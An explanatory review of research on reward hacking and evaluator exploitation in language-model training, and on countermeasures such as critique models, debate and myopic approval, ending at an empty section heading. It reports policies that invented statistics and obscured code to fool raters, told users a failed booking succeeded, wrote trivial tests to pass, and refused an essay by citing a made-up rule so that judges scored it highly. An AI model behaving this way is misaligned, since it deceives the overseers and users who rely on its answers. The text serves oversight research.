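# Countermeasures to evaluator exploitation: critique models, debate, process supervision and myopic approval

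## How models learn to mislead the people who rate them

A chat assistant goes through at least two rounds of training. The model first learns to predict text, and later learns to give answers that people approve of. The standard method for the second round is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kind they rated highly more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. They often can't when the question is hard and they have little time, and then the model is rewarded for answers that look right, even if they are wrong.

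Reward hacking is getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. Evaluator exploitation is reward hacking in which a model wins approval for wrong answers because of the rater's mistakes. The four main countermeasures are giving the rater another model's critique of the answer, having two models argue in front of the rater, rewarding individual steps of the work, and training a model one step at a time on an overseer's forecast of where each step leads.

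### From ratings to a reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of reward. The oracle reward measures what the designers want, such as whether a program is correct. Establishing it usually requires experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The human reward is an individual rater's judgment made under time pressure. Collecting one for every answer during training is also too expensive, so developers collect a limited set of ratings, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and use its predictions to score answers. These scores are the training reward, the only one of the three used to train the policy, which is the model being trained. The reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses. If raters tend to approve of assertive, flattering or long-winded answers, it will tend to score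 such answers highly too.

Developers can also have a language model grade the answers instead of a human. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that practitioners fall back on learned rewards for proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers, which don't allow the exact automatic checks possible for final answers in mathematics and unit tests in code. Model graders are overconfident, the order of the options sways them, and a single token can sometimes fool them. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 avoided neural reward models for reasoning altogether because of reward hacking and cost. The word "judge" refers to both human raters and model graders.

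Why does training find the judge's mistakes, when nobody points it at them? Some arithmetic from Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, makes it plain. Say the policy answers correctly a share *a* of the time. The judge accepts right answers at some rate TPR (the true-positive rate) and wrong answers at some rate FPR (the false-positive rate, a false positive being a wrong answer that the judge takes for a right one). Then

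acceptance = *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR.

Training raises the left-hand side through whichever term on the right is easiest to change. The policy may be unable to answer hard questions correctly but still able to adopt a steadier tone or invent a quotation. By the same expression, acceptance can exceed true accuracy by at most 1 − *a*, so there is little to exploit when the policy is nearly always right, and the risk is greatest when it is mostly wrong.

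Policies don't learn every mistake a judge makes, though. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that when a judge rewarded an isolated wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question but did not carry the error over to others. A consistent blind spot did spread. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the policy then refused 98% of such capitals on new questions, even though it still knew most of them. A judge's error rate may therefore overstate the harm done by random errors and understate the harm done by a small but consistent weakness.

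### The experiment on human raters

Researchers had long expected RLHF to teach models to fool people. Wen and colleagues tested this with human raters on two tasks where they could establish whether an answer was correct.

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The policy picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already decided which answer was right. The programming task used the APPS benchmark, and the policy wrote a Python program for each problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem, which had 34 on average.

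For question answering, the team tried a task-specific reward model, trained on human verdicts on arguments of this type, and a general one, trained on preferences from ChatbotArena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they first watched how their raters worked. The raters wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between human raters. The policies were small models, Llama-2-7B for question answering and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming.

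The human evaluation then took about 150 hours. The team hired thirty-five experienced readers through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them three minutes per question, with access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

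Approval went up in all three settings and correctness barely moved.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

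With two options, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The last column matters most for evaluator exploitation. The team computed it only on items that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which items it failed. Reduced effort doesn't explain the rise either, because raters used their full three minutes on questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, making more errors after the policy was trained than before.

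The raters' written comments suggest how the policy misled them. Before RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were often incoherent and might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were coherent and cited invented statistics or real fragments of the passage chosen to fit. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs now tended to pass. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before RLHF, the policy's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the rater's first test.

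To test whether the reward was to blame or any further training would have had the same effect, Wen and colleagues report a control in an appendix. They trained the policies on the oracle reward itself and had raters evaluate 160 of the 250 items per task again. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose far less than under the ordinary training reward. In question answering, the oracle reward depended only on choosing the right answer and ignored the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and raters often marked themselves unsure. Some of the difference in false positives on that task may therefore be due to poorly written arguments. The programming result is cleaner, since raters there became both more confident and better calibrated.

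### The failed replication

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and doubted that the training was ordinary RLHF.

Critics found two serious problems in the question-answering task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the passage, so they could only score how plausible an argument sounded, not whether it was correct. The policy saw the passage, but cut to about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to settle the question. Under these conditions the policy could learn to persuade but not to be right. When the critics reran the original code, the policy ended up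 giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the setting with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward rose too, so RLHF had made the model better. When they shortened the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but they still saw no reward hacking, which they defined as reward going up while accuracy goes down. This definition is stricter than the original claim, which was only that approval rose and correctness didn't.

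The replicators acknowledge that they tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In programming, they found milder versions of the same trouble. Roughly a third of the problem statements were cut short, and programs were capped at 384 tokens, which could itself encourage dense code. They did not retrain the model with these faults corrected.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They say that withholding the passage imitates raters who have too little time to check a long article against every argument, and that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short. The critics answer that the original paper mentions neither choice. They have the stronger argument on this point, because the paper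 claimed to be novel in showing that misleading behaviour had emerged from standard practice.

The question-answering figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a well-built RLHF pipeline produces a misleading model. They are still informative about a narrower case, in which the policy has no way to find the right answer and the judge can't check the one it gives. As tasks get harder, judges will lose the ability to check answers, but a capable policy may still be able to find them. The rise to 72% suggests that when the policy can find the right answer, giving it may be an easier way to win approval than misleading the judge.

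### Other judges, and newer models

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had himself helped to demonstrate it for a different source of ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users simulated by other language models. A booking assistant whose booking tool had failed learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, it identified them from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. Using a model judge to filter the training conversations helped in some settings but taught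 the model subtler manipulation in others. The study's obvious weakness is that the users were simulated and the experimenters wrote in their taste for flattery. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar behavior in a less staged study. RLHF raised the share of answers with a top rating to above 80%, while empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, weasel words and unverified claims all became more frequent in the paper's marketplace test.

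*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) found the same pattern when it trained small policies on grade-school arithmetic against model judges that saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. None of the twelve pairings of policy and judge raised accuracy on fresh problems by more than four points, yet the judge's acceptance rate rose in all eleven pairings where it was recorded. In the worst pairing, a judge with about a billion parameters went from accepting 62% of answers to accepting practically all of them, while true accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. A stronger judge held up much better, but it also accepted some wrong answers. One such answer correctly stated that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

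With the answer key as reward, Wang's larger policy gained about five points from the same training recipe, so the judge was responsible for its flat accuracy. The smaller policy had no detectable gain even with the answer key, so only its losses in accuracy remain to be explained. Zhou ran a similar control on a newer model family, Qwen3, with the model acting as its own judge. Acceptance rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%, and the inflation disappeared when exact answers were the reward. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low in that run by suppressing the model's reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank to roughly ten points, as the ceiling of 1 − *a* would predict. These are small models doing easy arithmetic, far less capable than frontier models, but the baseline in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also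 learned to fool its judge.

Zhou also found that requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the policy's cut its false-positive rate from 72% to about 1%. A judge that can solve the problem should probably always do this. The method doesn't help with problems the judge can't solve, which are the ones people want the countermeasures for.

### Hacks in one step and in several

All these failures happen within a single answer. The policy writes something wrong but persuasive, and the judge approves it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this a single-step reward hack, an undesired action that receives a high reward. Its example is sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they already believe.

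In a multi-step reward hack, a model earns high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, a model might first write tests for a programming problem and then write the program. The judge checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not that they cover the problem, and then scores the program on those tests. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same expected output, followed by a trivial program that passed them. Each step looks acceptable on its own, and the fault shows only when the two are considered together. The model learned this strategy because the reward for passing the tests also reinforced writing easy ones.

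Because of that backward flow, better judging alone may not be enough. A policy that acts over more steps has more chances to weaken a later check or steer into situations its overseers have never seen, and it may arrive at plans that no overseer understands.

Critique models and debate are aimed mainly at persuasive wrong answers. A critique model gives the judge a list of the answer's alleged faults, while debate rewards a second model for beating the answer. Process supervision rewards each step instead of the finished result, but the reinforcement learning that produced the easy tests already had step-level rewards. Farquhar and colleagues propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which trains each action only on its immediate reward. That reward includes an overseer's forecast of the action's later usefulness, made without waiting to see the outcome. Writing easy tests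 therefore earns no reward from the program that later passes them. MONA does not reduce sycophancy, because a flattering answer is still rewarded immediately.

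## How to measure whether a countermeasure works

A countermeasure to evaluator exploitation works if the judge approves fewer wrong answers with it than without it, and if this remains true while a policy is trained to get the judge's approval. Testing this requires baselines, a judge weaker than the policy, and tasks with correct answers that are available to the experimenters but not to the judge. The experimenters count the judge's mistakes on a fixed set of answers, then count them again during training. A careless choice of tasks, judge, baselines or measurements can make a useless method look good.

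### Tasks and judges

Ground truth has to stay out of the judge's prompt and the reward. Zhou does this with a "hidden anchor", which checks whether each final answer exactly matches a known solution and has no effect on training.

Answer keys also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers, report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a common coding benchmark. In one audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Such errors can be mistaken for evaluator exploitation. Wang checked 300 answers that judges had accepted but the key had marked wrong, and found that the software had misread 5.7% of them. Most of the misread answers came from one pairing of policy and judge.

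The judge should be weaker than the policy but still able to use its arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater with four judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. When the same model argues and judges, there is no gap in ability for a countermeasure to bridge. At the other extreme, Gemma 7B did no better after reading a debate than it did alone, probably because it couldn't use the arguments. A result from one judge may therefore depend more on that judge's ability than on the method.

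### What to compare against

The simplest baseline is the judge alone, with no help from a stronger model. A countermeasure that can't beat this baseline adds work without improving the judgments.

Consultancy is the usual second baseline. One model, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge may question it, but no opposing model argues back. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the consultant's answer, and it is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues meant this to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it chose, which is much closer to how people use a chat assistant.

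The choice between the two versions has a large effect on the result. Suppose the judge believes a share *s* of the arguments for right answers and a share *f* of the arguments for wrong ones, and that the consultant, left to itself, picks the right answer a share *c* of the time. With two possible answers per question, the judge's accuracy is

assigned consultancy = ½ × *s* + ½ × (1 − *f*)

open consultancy = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *f*).

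A judge that believes everything, so that *s* and *f* are both 1, scores 50% in assigned consultancy. In open consultancy it scores *c*, which was 88% on Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks. The judge is equally gullible in both cases, so the whole difference comes from forcing the consultant to defend answers it rejects. Assigning sides doesn't lower the judge's score in debate this way, because the judge hears both answers defended whoever picks the sides. Beating assigned consultancy is therefore weak evidence for debate, as Kenton and colleagues concede. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the finding that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate comes from experiments that assigned the consultant's answer.

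Open consultancy can mislead in the other direction, because a judge that always believes a consultant who is right 88% of the time scores 88% without catching any errors. Kenton and colleagues' judges came close to this. They were accurate when the consultant was right and inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, where one debater picks its side and an opponent must take the other, the same judges did somewhat worse when the chosen answer was right and much better when it was wrong. An average over all questions can hide that difference, so experimenters should report the two cases separately.

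Assigning a consultant a side also changes which wrong answers it defends. Many are answers to questions of ordinary difficulty, whereas a consultant that chooses its own side is wrong mostly on hard questions. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably why their judges missed more of the self-chosen errors. Tests with assigned sides therefore overstate how often a judge will meet a wrong answer and probably understate how hard it will be to spot.

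*Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions another baseline, double consultancy, which was the strongest in the experiments that introduced it. The judge reads a separate case for each answer, but the consultants don't reply to each other. If debate only matches double consultancy, the benefit came from hearing both sides, not from the rebuttals.

### Hidden texts and visible problems

In many oversight experiments, the arguing models can read an article that the experimenters withhold from the judge. The models quote passages, and a tool confirms that the quotations are genuine. If the judge then does better, the arguments may have helped it reason, or they may only have given it parts of the article. Kenton and colleagues included a control in which the judge could read the article. Every judge, even the weakest, did better with the article than with any of the protocols.

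On tasks in mathematics, logic and science, the same judges saw everything the debaters saw, so the debaters could help only by pointing out something the judges had overlooked or failed to understand. Debate gave the suitably weak judges little or no advantage over judging alone.

Hidden-text tasks are useful because they resemble the situation of a rater who has three minutes to judge a long document, which is a real cause of bad ratings. But a better search tool or more time may solve that problem. Testing whether a method will help a judge with a proof it can read but not follow requires a task where everything is visible. The dispute over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people was partly about this distinction, since the reward models for the question-answering task weren't given the passage.

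### Scoring the judge

A judge that accepts or rejects answers can produce four outcomes: accepting a right answer (a true positive, TP), rejecting a right answer (a false negative, FN), accepting a wrong answer (a false positive, FP) or rejecting a wrong answer (a true negative, TN). All the common measures combine the counts of these outcomes.

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

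macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's separate scores on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by handling only the more common type. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

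In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are right. Without help, the judge accepts 66 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. With help, it accepts 63 right answers and 6 wrong ones.

| Measure | Judge alone | Judge with help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 87% |
| False-positive rate | 50% | 20% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Accuracy rises by only six points, partly because the judge rejects three more correct answers when it has help, while the false-positive rate falls by more than half. Accuracy also overrates indiscriminate judges. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would be 70% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 100% and a macro-F1 of 0.41. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports macro-F1 instead.

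Performance gap recovered puts the improvement on a scale between a floor and a ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (ceiling accuracy − accuracy alone).

If an ideally informed judge would reach 93% in the example, the help has recovered 6 of 12 points, or half the gap. On hidden-text tasks, this ceiling is easy to measure because the experimenters can give the judge the text. Visible tasks have no natural ceiling, so experimenters might use a stronger judge's accuracy or perfect accuracy, and the share of the gap recovered depends on which they pick.

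Accuracy also changes with the difficulty of the task, even if the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Suppose the policy now gets only 20 answers in 100 right. Without help, the judge's accuracy drops to 59%, and about 68% of the answers it rewards are wrong, up from 19% in the original example. With help, about 47% of the rewarded answers are wrong, which is a large improvement but still nearly half.

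### Why false positives matter most in training

False positives are usually treated as the most important errors to watch, because accepting a wrong answer trains the policy to produce more answers like it, while rejecting a right answer only loses one chance to learn from it. When the judge's errors are random, however, the two mistakes do about equal harm.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate*, worked this out for a common training method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average reward. Let *p* be the policy's share of wrong answers, η the learning rate, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and *J* the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Then *p* changes over time as

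d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)².

Every factor on the right except *J* is positive whenever the policy produces both right and wrong answers, so the sign of *J* determines whether errors become more or less common. If the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, errors eventually disappear, and noise only slows this down. If it accepts wrong answers more often, they eventually replace the right ones. In the invented example, help raises *J* from 0.44 to 0.70. An increase in the false positive rate lowers *J* as much as an equal increase in the false negative rate.

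Experiments with random errors roughly agree. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' coding runs at *J* = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) ran a larger sweep and found differences too small and irregular to show that either kind of error is generally worse, though it used only one random seed.

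False positives become more important relative to false negatives when a policy can produce them at will, because the policy can raise its reward by finding more false positives but gains nothing from a false negative. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic task in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy never started using it.

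Not all naturally occurring false positives grow, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on weak unit tests that let real bugs through. The share of reward going to wrong programs held steady in two families and drifted down in the third. The tests were too lenient but still favoured correct code on average. A flaw seems to be dangerous when the policy can already find it by chance and the judge reliably rewards it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy produced a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted that pattern. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of which flaw the policy would exploit first.

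### What happens under optimisation pressure

Rad and colleagues' equation gives the direction of learning for the judge's current error rates, which change as the policy changes. Wang's judges were frozen throughout, yet one with three billion parameters accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 86% after about 100 steps. For a seven-billion-parameter judge, the rate rose from 16% to 47%.

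Tests on fixed answers still have some predictive value. Wang measured how well each judge separated right from wrong answers at the start, using AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC were less deeply fooled by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the twelve pairings. But AUC predicts only loosely how long a judge will last. Two judges of the larger policy started with almost the same AUC, about 0.70, yet one was noticeably fooled after 18 steps and the other after 34.

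Gupta and Joshi note that most published figures still come from fixed answers. Kenton and colleagues likewise tested debate only with models they hadn't trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* later added that training.

Zhou's self-play experiment shows how much a fixed test can miss. A Qwen3 model answered grade-school arithmetic problems four times each and judged its own answers without an answer key. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. Two rounds of 128 problems each were enough to produce the inflated acceptance already described. On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, and *J* fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The judge still slightly preferred right answers, but the policy no longer learned anything useful from it.

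Judges that played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of the policy's errors before self-play and 92% after, and the larger Qwen3-14B went from 57% to 77%. When Zhou rewarded the policy only for answers that judges from three model families all accepted, the panel's false-positive rate still rose from 41% to 73%, and a judge outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often.

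The gap between acceptance and accuracy can be at most 1 − *a*, where *a* is the policy's accuracy. Zhou calculated this ceiling from accuracy before training and compared it with the gap after training.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap (points) | Observed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 | 74 |
| Arithmetic, 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 | 62 |
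| Arithmetic, 4B model, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 | 9 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions), 4B model | 89% | 11 | −4 |

The ceiling follows from arithmetic alone, so it shows where inflation is possible but does not predict that it will happen, and inflation did not occur on TruthfulQA. The large gaps come from the runs with reasoning suppressed, but a policy at the edge of its ability would have low accuracy even without suppression. For such cases, Zhou proposes a warning score, computed before training by multiplying the starting false-positive rate by 1 − *a*. This score ranked the settings by risk.

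Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first nearly eliminated false positives in arithmetic, but the method depends on how well the judge can solve the problems. If the judge solves each problem independently and accepts only exact matches, its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate, which is low for a judge that solves 93% of the problems. On harder programming tasks, the rule helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong.

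In the programming test, which needed no training, Zhou generated 16 programs per problem and picked the one the judge rated highest. The judge's approval rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for the best of 16, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. This best-of-*N* selection takes little compute and can test a judge under optimization pressure before a training run.

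One run isn't enough, either. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B and five random seeds, acceptance became inflated in three runs but not in the other two. A researcher who ran only one of those two could have declared the judge safe.

### Reasoning judges in real training

Judges that reason at length before giving a score do better on standard tests. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale checked whether this advantage holds when a policy is trained against such judges. They used open-ended requests, such as essays, which have no answer key. In place of ground truth, they used scores from 0 to 9 given by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model than the ones in training.

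The team trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce those scores from about 164,000 examples. Some learned to give the score directly, while others learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies of four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

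| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers (maximum 100) | Trained policies, as scored by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a written rubric | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation stage | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation stage | 89.3 | High scores |

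A judge's agreement on fixed answers did not predict these outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and the two 4B reasoning judges produced very different policies even though their agreement differed by less than one point. With the non-reasoning judges, policies eventually earned nearly the maximum reward from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

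The team learned from reading the outputs that the high scores in the last two rows were not a success for reasoning judges. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, the policy built on Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a made-up platform rule. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. gpt-oss-120b gave this output a 9. The trick still worked after the team rewrote the judge's instructions to target it.

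It also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the creative-writing part, the same small policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A version trained on pairwise comparisons scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, level with OpenAI's o3.

Part of the explanation may be that the reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and picked up its blind spots, so a policy that learned to fool them also learned to fool gpt-oss-120b. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. So when a second model stands in for ground truth, a rising score may mean only that the policy has learned to fool both models. The team inspected at least a hundred outputs by hand and found the trick in every one.

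## Giving the judge a model-written critique

If a judge overlooks mistakes, another model can look for them first. The policy answers a question, a critic model reads both and lists apparent mistakes, and the judge reads all three texts before giving a verdict. That verdict becomes the reward, as it would without a critic, so a developer can add this step to an existing training pipeline without changing the rest.

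The method relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer may need an hour to find an input that makes a program fail, but once a critic has identified one, running the program on it takes seconds. A critique that only describes the program as "fragile" saves the reviewer no time, and one that reports a nonexistent bug wastes time or, worse, persuades the reviewer to reject a good program.

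### Training the critic

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to imitate human critiques of model-written summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and people wrote down the flaws they saw. The same models also learned to predict whether a summary had any flaws and whether a person would find a given critique valid and helpful. The team used these predictions as filters, because the models produced a critique even when the summary was perfect.

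McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, instead trained a critic of computer code with RLHF. Their critic, CriticGPT, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family and learned in four steps:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and described it as if they had caught it in a code review. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries.
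2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one caught the inserted bug, left out anything serious, invented bugs or complained about trifles, and gave it an overall score.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall scores.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The inserted bugs make critiques easier to rate. A contractor who reads an obscure claim about unaltered code may not know whether it is true, or whether the critique missed something more important, and so may reward style. A contractor who knows of a bug in the code can at least see which critiques caught it. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in the team's automated tests.

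### How much the critic should say

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real fault and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance after training. For each answer, they generated 28 candidate critiques, each made up of comments attached to quoted passages, and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised.

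A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more invented ones. The settings tested gave critiques with two to five comments on average, and the standard version of CriticGPT made about four. Changing λ doesn't require retraining, so the same critic can serve reviewers who want few false alarms and reviewers who want thorough critiques.

The team didn't know which setting would produce the best policy, because finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a policy for each one. The best setting probably depends on the judge. A rater who can run the program loses a few minutes checking an invented bug, but a rater who can't check it may reject a correct answer, so a shorter critique is safer for that rater.

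### What human raters gained

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, some raters worked alone and others saw eight model-written critiques of each summary, with duplicates removed and the most promising at the top. Raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws. Raters working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 78% and 4.9 for raters with critiques. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though raters also found more serious ones.

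We can't tell from these counts alone whether raters noticed more real flaws or accepted bad critiques. The team also asked people to write misleading summaries with a hard-to-spot flaw and to describe that flaw. Other raters found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The summary writers judged 71% of the raters' criticisms valid when the raters had critiques and 73% when they didn't, so accuracy barely fell. Even with eight critiques to read, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

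Saunders and colleagues also compared five models of different capability. Raters found no flaw in more than 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% for the weakest. When a better model's summary did have a flaw, a critique was less likely to identify it. But better models also wrote better critiques, and this effect was stronger, so they criticised their own flawed summaries more successfully than weaker models criticised theirs. If that pattern held generally, critics could keep pace with the policies they criticise.

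The team had no strong reason to think the trend would hold. It was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting, and they didn't know whether it would persist if reinforcement learning trained both the answering model and the critic. They also found signs that models could recognise a flawed answer but could not, or did not, describe the flaw. This gap did not clearly narrow in larger models.

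CriticGPT faced a harder test, because the contractors it competed with had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. It still caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. Contractors who didn't know which critiques came from a model preferred the model's in more than 80% of comparisons on code with inserted bugs and in 63% on code with natural ones. The natural bugs were easier for people to find, because a rater had already caught each of them.

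McAleese and colleagues also had contractors start from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. These human-critic teams wrote more thorough critiques than contractors did alone and caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone. They invented fewer bugs than the critic but more than unaided contractors did. Human review therefore removed some of the critic's false claims, but seeing those claims also led contractors to make some errors they wouldn't have made alone.

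The team then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group and the reviewers had just read its criticisms of them.

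McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but they note that it might not, because a critic could remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. In Yue and Vance's experiments, consistent errors are the kind that spread to new questions. The code was also short, with no projects spanning several files. OpenAI acknowledges in *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* that supervising future agents will require methods that help people understand long and complex tasks.

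The newer of these two human studies is from 2024. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues cited both as evidence that critiques help people find flaws. Their own experiments used only model judges, so the results can't show how a contractor would respond to a critic built on a 2026 model.

### Critiques for model judges

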